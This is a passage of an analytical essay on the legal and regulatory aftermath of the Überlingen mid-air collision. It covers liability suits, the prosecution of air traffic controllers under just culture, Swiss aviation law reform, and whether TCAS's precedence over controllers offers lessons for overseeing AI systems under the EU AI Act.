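Nobody appealed. Skyguide's interim chief executive, Francis Schubert, said the company still believed that the causes were primarily systemic and lay in "the interplay between people, technology and procedures". The court refused to let Nielsen's superiors put all the blame on him. The Irish Times described the ruling as clearing his name, which slightly overstates it because he was not on trial.

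### Who answered for German airspace

The aircraft collided over Germany while a Swiss company was controlling them. Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for compensation, and on 27 July 2006 a court in Konstanz ruled in its favour.

The German constitution made air traffic control a task for the state. The court held that Germany had breached the constitution by handing this task to Skyguide, a private Swiss firm, and that the task "has never been effectively transferred to Switzerland", Business Recorder reported. Germany was therefore liable for Skyguide's mistakes as though its own officials had made them, and it could not require the airline to seek compensation from Skyguide instead.

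Crews over Lake Constance had been calling Zurich and following its instructions for years, whether or not a valid treaty supported the arrangement. The ruling did not change who had been controlling the traffic, and the legal defect became important only when someone had to pay damages.

Germany appealed the Konstanz ruling but reached an agreement with the airline in late 2013. The agreement ended the case before a higher court had ruled, which left the legal issues unsettled.

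The airline was also sued in Konstanz, by Skyguide's liability insurer, for €2.5 million. The case opened in March 2008, after the airline had filed for bankruptcy in Russia. Such a claim depends on the airline's side also having been at fault, so the crew's decision to descend against their RA would be at issue.

Skyguide settled most of the families' claims out of court in 2003 and 2004, paying roughly 30,000 to 36,000 francs for each child who died. Some relatives sought more, but the Swiss Federal Court rejected their appeals in 2011.

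Both countries then worked on the legal gap. In 2009 Germany amended Article 87d of its constitution so that foreign air navigation organisations approved under European law could control its airspace. The Swiss federal government's draft aviation law, *Bundesgesetz über die Luftfahrt* (2008), proposed letting the government sign international air navigation agreements that included terms on liability for damage. An agreement delegating control of airspace on such terms would establish in advance who pays, which the Konstanz court had to work out four years after the collision.

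### The claim against the makers of TCAS

Relatives of some of the victims also sued two American companies, Honeywell and the TCAS manufacturer ACSS. A federal court in New Jersey declined to hear the case because it considered Spain a more suitable venue, so the relatives sued in Barcelona. The Spanish courts held the companies liable, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in 2015.

This can be reconciled with the BFU's report, even though the investigators found no malfunction and concluded that the Tupolev's crew should have followed TCAS. A product can be defective without malfunctioning, because its design may be unsafe or its instructions may leave users unprepared for a danger.

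The case against the design is that the system did not reverse its resolution advisories when one crew failed to follow theirs, a flaw that EUROCONTROL's engineers had identified in 2000. Following an advisory can be a crew's best option even if the system works badly when a crew doesn't follow one, and a manufacturer has to allow for users' foreseeable mistakes.

TCAS units from different makers must coordinate with each other, so no manufacturer could change the logic without a common standard, and the first proposed correction was incomplete. This is a good argument against blaming the manufacturers for failing to install the correction before July 2002, but a weaker excuse for not telling airlines that a reversal might not come.

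The other obvious target for a claim is the manufacturer's guide, which described TCAS as a "backup". A claimant has to show that a better text would have made a difference. The Tupolev's own manual already prohibited manoeuvres against an RA, and a crew who had not absorbed that prohibition might not have absorbed a clearer one either.

The precedence rule strengthens future claims of this kind. When a device only assists pilots, its manufacturer can blame their judgement if something goes wrong. That defence is much weaker once regulators require pilots to start following the device within five seconds.

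### Punishment and reporting

Vladimir Savchuk, a relative of one of the victims, argued for the Bülach convictions on Russian state television, saying that the families did not need to see the defendants punished but that others needed a warning. Some Russian commentators thought the sentences too mild. Caucasian Knot's *Relatives of the victims of the Boden Lake tragedy are dissatisfied* (2007) cites a report in the newspaper *Kommersant* that the court had not considered it necessary to hear the relatives.

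Prosecutors can also appeal to equality before the law. If a driver or a surgeon can face trial for a careless mistake that kills someone, it is not obvious why a controller should be exempt. In addition, Swiss law obliges prosecutors, in principle, to pursue the offences they learn of.

Controllers and pilots answer with the principle of just culture, which holds that staff should not be punished for honest errors they report, though they may be for gross negligence or wilful violations. Their argument is mainly practical. Often the only person who knows about a dangerous slip is the one who made it. If reporting it may lead to a criminal record, that person has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the next controller could then make the same mistake.

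The BFU found some evidence for this at Skyguide, where some controllers distrusted the internal reporting scheme before the collision. But they mainly feared punishment by their own managers, and a law that restrains only prosecutors would not remove that fear.

Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. Zurich's managers knew about two earlier incidents involving a controller working alone, and they kept the practice. The case for prosecution is strongest here. The threat of a trial can do little to stop a controller from overlooking an aircraft, because he doesn't do it deliberately. But managers who approve a roster have months to consider what might go wrong, and the threat may well make them more careful.

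The Bülach verdict is therefore easier to reconcile with just culture than a conviction of Nielsen would have been. It still doesn't fit perfectly, because managers can make honest errors too, and the charges required the prosecution to prove only negligence, not gross negligence.

### Controllers convicted in Japan and Switzerland

After the near miss over Suruga Bay, Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee controller who had given the wrong flight number and the supervisor who had failed to notice. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both in 2006, but the Tokyo High Court convicted them in 2008, and Japan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals in 2010. The trainee received a sentence of one year and the supervisor 18 months, both suspended. Prosecutors did not charge the captain who had kept descending against his collision-avoidance system's resolution advisory (RA).

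The Japanese controllers had made a mistake in an encounter that injured 100 people, but Swiss controllers have since faced trial over near misses. Article 237 of the Swiss criminal code makes it an offence to endanger people's lives by disrupting public traffic, even if nobody is hurt. Negligence is enough for a conviction and can bring a sentence of up to three years. The Bülach defendants had faced the same kind of charge alongside manslaughter.

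| Event | Controllers charged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Suruga Bay, January 2001 | Trainee and supervisor | Acquitted, then convicted on appeal; final in 2010 |
| Überlingen, July 2002 | Second controller, on his break | Acquitted in 2007 |
| Zurich airport, March 2011 | Tower controller | Acquitted, convicted on appeal, finally acquitted after a Federal Court ruling in 2019 |
| Zurich airport, August 2012 | Tower controller | Convicted, then acquitted on appeal in 2021 |
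| South-east of Zurich, April 2013 | En-route controller | Convicted; Federal Court upheld the verdict in 2019 |

Fabian Hummel, the controller in the 2011 case, describes it in *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023). Two aircraft began taking off on crossing runways at Zurich before one of the pilots noticed the other aircraft and stopped. Hummel lost his place in the tower two weeks later and did not work there as a fully qualified controller again until the end of 2021.

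The prosecutor argued that only chance and one pilot's reaction had prevented a collision, and that Hummel had been attending to a calibration flight instead of the runways. According to 1815.ch's *Fluglotse steht wegen Beinahe-Kollision vor Gericht*, the prosecutor asked for a suspended fine of 180 daily units of 100 francs. The Bülach court had acquitted Hummel because it could not convict him of something that had not happened. The prosecution's appeal succeeded in December 2018 (Obergericht des Kantons Zürich, *Urteil vom 4. Dezember 2018*). Ten months later the Federal Court overturned the conviction.

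Hummel and Baumgartner say that acquittal depended mainly on how the court assessed the danger, so a controller who makes a similar mistake with the aircraft a little closer together could still be convicted. In the 2012 case, by contrast, the appeal court confirmed that the controller had acted neither negligently nor wilfully, according to Skyguide.

Prosecutors built the 2011 case on the accident investigators' report, which Switzerland publishes. This use of the report worries controllers more than the fines do. The report is meant to prevent accidents, and it depends on people explaining frankly what they did. If it can lead to charges, sensible lawyers will advise them to say less. Hummel admits that his defence held back some of its arguments while the prosecutor was deciding whether to charge him.

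Meanwhile, safety improved without a conviction. Hummel and Baumgartner count 21 changes at the airport and Skyguide after the incident, including adding controllers at busy times, improving conflict alerts and moving most calibration flights to the night. When the Bülach court acquitted him, it also recommended systemic measures.

### What European law protects

Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on reporting aviation safety events, has applied since November 2015. It requires pilots, controllers and certain other staff to report specified events, normally within 72 hours, and gives people who report some protection. Its definition of just culture protects actions, omissions and decisions in keeping with a person's experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts (quoted in Keusch and Dubach, 2024, *Safety Culture Just Culture*, a presentation from FOCA,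 the Swiss regulator).

The regulation restricts the use of reports as evidence and calls on states not to prosecute the unintentional breaches the reports reveal. But Keusch and Dubach point out that it makes far-reaching exceptions for national law. An EU country can generally still prosecute a negligent controller under its criminal code. The regulation does more to protect staff against their employers, which is what Skyguide's controllers had needed in 2002.

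Much depends on what counts as gross negligence. FOCA uses a substitution test, which asks whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same thing in the same position. Keusch and Dubach apply it to a controller who cleared an aircraft for take-off without saying its call sign, so that two crews thought the clearance was theirs. He had broken the rules, but FOCA did not consider it gross negligence and opened no criminal proceedings. It treated a seaplane pilot who flew at 200 to 400 feet over a lake for several minutes more severely, because an expert found it hard to believe that he had done so by accident. FOCA fined him and withdrew his licence for one to two months.

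The Japanese trainee also made a mistake with a call sign, and he was convicted of a crime. The difference in outcome may be due as much to the injuries as to the degree of carelessness.

The test suits individual slips much better than decisions about how to run a control centre, because every individual passes it when a whole workplace has drifted into a dangerous habit. Any of Nielsen's colleagues might have worked alone that night, since most of them routinely did. Zurich's managers could also have cited other centres, as they had told the regulator that single-controller working was common in Europe.

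### Reform in Switzerland

Controllers, pilots and airlines responded to the Swiss convictions by campaigning for a change in the law. IFATCA and other organisations wrote to the ministers of justice and transport after the conviction in the 2013 case, and Swiss aviation bodies founded a joint Just Culture Platform. In December 2022 the government said it favoured separate rules for particular industries over a single rule covering medicine, nuclear power and transport. A Swiss federal government report examined options including lifting the duty to prosecute through special legislation and changing how the law treats negligent endangerment under Article 237.

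FOCA's plan has three stages. The first is an ordinance that spares people who report from its own administrative penalties, the second a revision of the Aviation Act, and the third a further ordinance to match it. BAZL's *Änderung des Luftfahrtgesetzes* (2024), an explanatory report that FOCA published under its German initials, put the draft act out for consultation in August 2024. As Keusch and Dubach had described it that May, the draft would do three things:

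- limit the use of reports as evidence, to a degree that depends on the type of proceedings
- rule out prosecution under the Aviation Act when the authorities know of a safety event only from a report made in time, unless the person acted intentionally or with gross negligence
- restrict punishment under Article 237 for people who were negligent but only slightly at fault, and who helped the accident investigators

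The last of these might have spared Hummel his eight years in the courts. It would not have helped the Bülach defendants against the manslaughter charge, because the draft does not change other offences in the criminal code, such as negligent bodily harm. FOCA stresses that the draft offers no general immunity.

Bluewin's *Airports and airlines should be able to use facial recognition* reports that the revised act would also have the federal Attorney General's office investigate aviation accidents and serious incidents. One national office would see more of these cases than a local prosecutor and could learn how air traffic control works. It would not necessarily be more lenient, since federal prosecutors brought the only one of the three Swiss near-miss cases to end in a conviction.

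The Swiss Pirate Party's consultation response, *Vernehmlassung Luftfahrtgesetz* (2024), argues that the draft aviation law would seriously weaken the public's right to see official documents. The government says organisations will withhold information if they fear publication. The party replies that organisations always have a reason to withhold it, because the regulator can act on it too. That is a fair point about organisations, whose failures mattered most at Zurich. It is less persuasive about an individual controller, who may be willing to tell an investigator something he would not want published.

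Just culture has also been used to justify removing a protection from people questioned in accident investigations. Investigators previously had to tell them that they could refuse to answer. FFAC's *Gesetzesaenderungen 2024 betr. Revision VSZV* (2025), a commentary on the revised ordinance, says the government removed that provision because it considered a right to silence contrary to just culture. According to the commentary, an ordinance may not be enough to impose a duty to testify. Such a duty is reasonable if the answers stay with the investigators, but the 2011 case showed that a published report can easily reach a prosecutor.

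On 18 June 2026 the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, passed the revision of the Aviation Act by 130 votes to 60, according to *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026) from the Swiss aero club, AeCS. The bill then went to the Council of States, whose committee had finished deliberating by 19 August, as the Swiss Parliament's *Luftfahrtgesetz. Änderung* records. Both chambers must agree on the text before it can become law.

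## How far the precedence rule carries beyond collision avoidance

For about half a minute, a pilot with an RA must put a machine's advice above a controller's order. Scholars have asked what this implies for other machines that share decisions with people. Johannes Weyer, a sociologist of technology in Dortmund, takes the widest view in *Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems* (2006). He used Überlingen as a case study of "hybrid systems", in which people and machines both make decisions. He distinguished central control of such systems, where one body with an overall view gives the orders, from decentralised self-organisation, where the participants settle matters among themselves.

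In *Creating order in hybrid systems*, Weyer and Reineke (2005) had already applied this distinction to aviation, treating controllers as central control and two TCAS computers that agree on directions as self-organisation. Weyer and Reineke concluded that aviation could rely on either, but "you cannot do both at once".

ICAO's rule suggests that aviation can combine central control and self-organisation by alternating between them. The controller directs the aircraft until a resolution advisory sounds, the computers determine the direction until "clear of conflict", and the controller then resumes. In 2002 the rules did not clearly define when the handover occurred. The computers' coordination is also less spontaneous than "self-organisation" implies, because both run logic that standards committees wrote. Weyer and Reineke mention a mixed type that fits better, central control of decentralised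 systems, but they thought nobody yet had a theory of it.

Their "automation paradox" has held up better. The paradox is that designers relieved pilots of deciding whether to climb or descend, but left them with the harder decision of whether to trust the device's instruction. Their account of the cockpit attributes the copilot's side of the argument to the captain, but the paradox describes the instructor's position well. The precedence rule settles most of the decision about trust in advance.

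Weyer and Reineke doubted that connecting TCAS to the autopilot would remove human decisions, because software engineers would make them instead, long before the flight and without experience of flying. The reversal flaw supports their argument, since version 7.0 calculated as if its own crew were always following the RA.

They also feared a "double trap", in which either self-organising machines get out of control or the measures to control them become totalitarian. TCAS is weak evidence for either danger, because it can only advise a change of vertical speed and its advice lapses within about a minute.

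### Two advisers and a crew who chose

*Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022), a chapter on cockpit design, puts the change more strongly, saying that with TCAS, authority moved from the ground to the aircraft and "from humans to machines". Authority does move from the ground to the aircraft, but only briefly. The claim that it moved from humans to machines needs qualifying, because TCAS could not operate the Tupolev's controls or stop the instructor from descending.

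The crew over Lake Constance had to choose between instructions from a device and from another person. The title of a 2013 post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, *Why Should I Obey a Machine?*, makes this sound like a choice between a device and a person's own judgement, but the crew would have been following an outside instruction either way. The case is therefore direct evidence about how to rank two advisers, but much weaker evidence about machines that take control from people.

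The scale engineers commonly use to grade automation measures how much the machine does, not whose advice counts when two advisers disagree. Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, presents a version that runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it ignores the human. TCAS fits level 4 because it suggests a single action, while an autopilot that announces the resolution advisory and flies it would be at about level 6.5. According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5. Yet the precedence rule puts the crew under the same duty with either system.

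Controllers and TCAS could also avoid contradicting each other, without a precedence rule, by giving different kinds of instructions. In January 2008, Barry Kirwan, who coordinated safety research at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre, discussed having controllers order only turns once two aircraft were close enough for TCAS to act. TCAS gives only vertical advice, so a crew could follow both. An order to turn would have left the Tupolev's crew free to follow the TCAS instruction to climb.

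Kirwan noted that a turn may separate aircraft more slowly than a climb or descent, that a crew already turning may find an RA hard to fly, and that the turn may take them towards other traffic. The controller would also have to know that an RA was near, perhaps from an STCA that predicted it. Zurich's controller had lost his visual STCA and noticed the conflict at least seven seconds before the RAs. Kirwan claimed only that the idea deserved serious study. It shows that a precedence rule is necessary only where two sources can give instructions about the same thing.

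### What justifies ranking the machine first

TCAS only chooses a vertical manoeuvre, and that choice depends almost entirely on the vertical distance between the aircraft. Regulators could therefore list the main exceptions to following its advice, such as a stall or a "pull up" warning. The precedence rule seems to require that such a list be possible. A machine that chose whole routes would leave out too many considerations for anyone to list, and people would have to weigh its advice case by case.

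Kirwan called automatic execution of RAs contentious, though he noted that many people saw it as an obvious solution for such a narrow, hurried task. He thought its supporters would have to show a large safety gain, perhaps tenfold, to overcome doubts about trust and equipment failures, and pilots would probably keep a veto.

A shortage of time strengthens the case for precedence but is not essential to it. Pilots flying in cloud learn to trust their instruments over their sense of balance, however long they stay in it, because thinking longer would not correct that sense. Inagaki believed that TCAS left pilots enough time to "validate the given warning", whereas a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact. That is optimistic, because the crew must begin to respond within five seconds. More time helps only if the crew can use it to get better information than the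 machine has.

Inagaki's strongest evidence on time pressure is that in 359 head-on and rear-end collisions in Japan, 37.9 percent of drivers neither braked nor steered. This is a good argument for a car that brakes by itself when the driver does nothing, but the Tupolev's crew did act, quickly and in the wrong direction.

He also gives an example of a simple rule failing under pressure. If an engine fails during take-off, pilots should stop if they are below a set decision speed and continue if they are above it. The FAA found that 58 percent of runway overrun accidents after abandoned take-offs between 1959 and 1990 came from pilots wrongly stopping above that speed. A clear precedence rule may likewise fail if pilots don't practise following it.

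The most natural reason for deferring to TCAS is that it has better information, but its information was incomplete too. *A systemic perspective of situation awareness*, a study of the collision, describes awareness as distributed over people and machines. On that view, the two computers had information about which way each aircraft should go, the controller knew what he had ordered, and neither had the other's information. Inagaki gives a list of design principles, taken partly from a 1998 ICAO publication, which includes the requirement that each part of a system "must have knowledge of the others' intent". TCAS and the controller did not meet that standard. The precedence rule makes up for this by specifying which source the crew should follow when they cannot combine the two.

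Coordination is another reason to give TCAS precedence, since a crew who disobey it can defeat the other crew's manoeuvre. But a warning can take precedence without coordination, as ground-proximity warnings do. They outrank TCAS resolution advisories, although no other crew has to respond. Auto-GCAS, a system on some combat aircraft, goes further. If the pilot does not respond to a warning of high ground, it takes control, flies the aircraft clear and hands control back. Inagaki uses Auto-GCAS to argue that the principle "the human must be in command" cannot always hold. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, likewise conclude that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context.

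A machine meant to catch another layer's mistakes must be independent of that layer. A device that relied on the Zurich controller to notice the conflict would have been as late as he was. The independence does not have to be complete. TCAS is only partly independent, because it and the controller's radar both use the altitude that a transponder reports. The precedence rule offers no protection against an error that both share.

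The collision-avoidance system's precedence is limited because it has a defined beginning and end. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a test environment for detecting conflicts between aircraft, concludes from Überlingen that RAs "must always take precedence over controller clearances". This summarizes the rule fairly but leaves out when the precedence starts.

*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational* (2026) uses the collision to test software that checks spoken air traffic control against written procedures. The software must work out which aircraft an instruction was for, how that aircraft was moving, and whether the instruction came before or after the RA became active. Under today's rule, the Zurich controller's first instruction was valid when he began it but stopped applying when the RA sounded. The RA already outranked his second instruction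 when he gave it, though he could not know this. Timing affects which duty applied at each moment, but an RA overrides an instruction even if the instruction came first.

The end matters because it limits a crew's time in airspace that nobody is keeping clear, which was part of Ladkin's objection.

### Whether anyone can check the logic

People who must obey a machine need good grounds for believing that it works. Ladkin and Peter Brooker, a former chief scientist at the British air traffic company NATS, disagreed about how much proof they need. Ladkin had recommended proving mathematically that the TCAS algorithms have the properties they should. Brooker called this unwise in a 2008 *Safety Science* paper on the collision, according to Ladkin (2012), in *Aerial Collision Avoidance*. Ladkin replied that EUROCONTROL had known of the reversal flaw in 2000 and that it had stayed in the standard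 until 2008, an inertia he thought some would find scandalous.

His reply is stronger as a complaint about delay than as an argument for verification, because engineers had found the flaw without a formal proof. Proving that version 7.0 matched its specification would not have revealed the flaw, because the flaw was in the specification. Verification would have helped if someone had asked for proof that TCAS could recover whenever one crew disobeyed it.

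Engineers who did not make the equipment found the flaw, which shows the value of letting outsiders inspect a system's logic. But they could not make anyone act on what they found. A regulator who requires people to obey a system should therefore also set a deadline for correcting its known faults.

### Rules that give a person the last word

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act addresses the opposite concern, that people may defer to a machine too readily. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it.

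Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements were to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft equipment under either timetable. The Act leaves civil aviation mostly to its own safety law, and Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. TCAS II would probably fall outside the Act anyway, because the definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

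The Act and the precedence rule are easier to reconcile than they look, because the rule governs what a pilot should do and Article 14 is about what a designer must make possible. A pilot can physically ignore an RA, and may decline one that would endanger the aircraft. The difference is that European aviation law forbids the pilot to reverse it. A regulator who read Article 14 as giving the overseer a free choice every time would bring back the uncertainty of 2002, when neither crew could rely on the other to follow TCAS.

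EASA is now working out the aviation version. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates EASA's first proposal to 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, and wants a framework that could later extend beyond the areas listed in Article 108. The proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). A second proposal, due in 2026, was to add the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

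In a separate concept paper, EASA looks ahead to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. EASA (2026) called its approach "human-centred, risk-based and life-cycle oriented" in a paper for a conference that September.

These levels describe how people and AI divide the work. TCAS would look like simple assistance because it advises a pilot who flies by hand, but its instructions take precedence over a controller's. Rules for human-AI teams therefore need to specify separately which instruction an operator should follow when a machine and another person give opposite ones.

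People in aviation favoured human authority long before the AI Act. Inagaki (2018) traces the reluctance to let TCAS carry out its own advice to human-centred automation, the idea that people, not machines, should make the final decision. The strongest argument against applying that idea everywhere is that people cannot always exercise the authority it gives them. JOLT Digest, the online companion to a Harvard law and technology journal, gives the example of social workers who use predictive software. Others blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates. If a law requires oversight that no one can reliably perform, someone will almost inevitably breach it.

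A pilot asked to judge an RA at night would be in much the same position. But the objection applies only to oversight during the encounter, and people can oversee TCAS at other times. Committees approve its logic, engineers compare its advice with radar recordings, and regulators investigate false alerts. Human judgement has improved the system most through this work, which takes months or years.

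### Extending the argument to learned systems

Vincent Bianco, a consultant and former manager in the FAA's air traffic organisation, thinks aviation has already settled whether AI may outrank a controller. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (May 2026), he writes that regulators accepted ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, because its authority is limited in scope and time and a human pilot carries out its advice. He also notes that it works only with aircraft that carry transponders, and that it went through about 15 years of research and testing before entering use. Katz and colleagues make the more modest claim that collision avoidance can serve as a case study for other safety-critical systems.

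Bianco's conditions are sensible, but his example of ACAS X proves less than he suggests. He writes that it has flown on commercial aircraft for years, but MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers?* (2025) described it as still under test in July 2025, and in April 2026 Congress was still anticipating a certification deadline for the airliner version. ACAS X also inherits its precedence from a rule that ICAO adopted in 2003 for TCAS, whose logic engineers wrote by hand, so no regulator has yet had to decide whether a learned system deserves that precedence on its own merits.

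The strongest objection to extending the rule to other systems is that TCAS had fixed, readable logic and a record in service. American airliners had carried it for about ten years when ICAO made the rule explicit. Katz and colleagues report that the risk of a mid-air collision for jet transports fell almost a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, while traffic grew eightfold. They credit TCAS with an important part of this, along with better air traffic control, training and procedures. A new system that had learned its behaviour from data would have no such record, and engineers might see it fail without being able to identify the faulty rule.

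However, logic that people can read is not always easy to change safely. James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid". The computer-calculated table in ACAS X is also fixed before take-off, and its designers have tested the system in millions of simulated near misses. When deciding which instruction should take precedence, it matters more that a system has fixed responses to a limited set of situations than whether a person or a computer produced them. A system that keeps learning in service, or accepts open-ended requests, would be much harder to test through simulation.

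Many AI tools do not need a precedence rule. Bianco discusses SMART, planning software that the FAA wants to use to predict and manage traffic flows. Its users should normally have time to question a proposed plan, and taking ten minutes to do so will not cause a collision.

When a tool has to act in seconds but has no track record, regulators have little basis for giving it priority over people. It can build a record by advising people first, but in 2002 TCAS was also advising crews, and many did not clearly know whether its instructions outranked a controller's. Engineers could avoid repeating this by first running a new system silently and comparing its advice with what people did. If they then show the advice to crews or controllers, the rules should state from the first day which instruction takes precedence, even if for now it is the human's.
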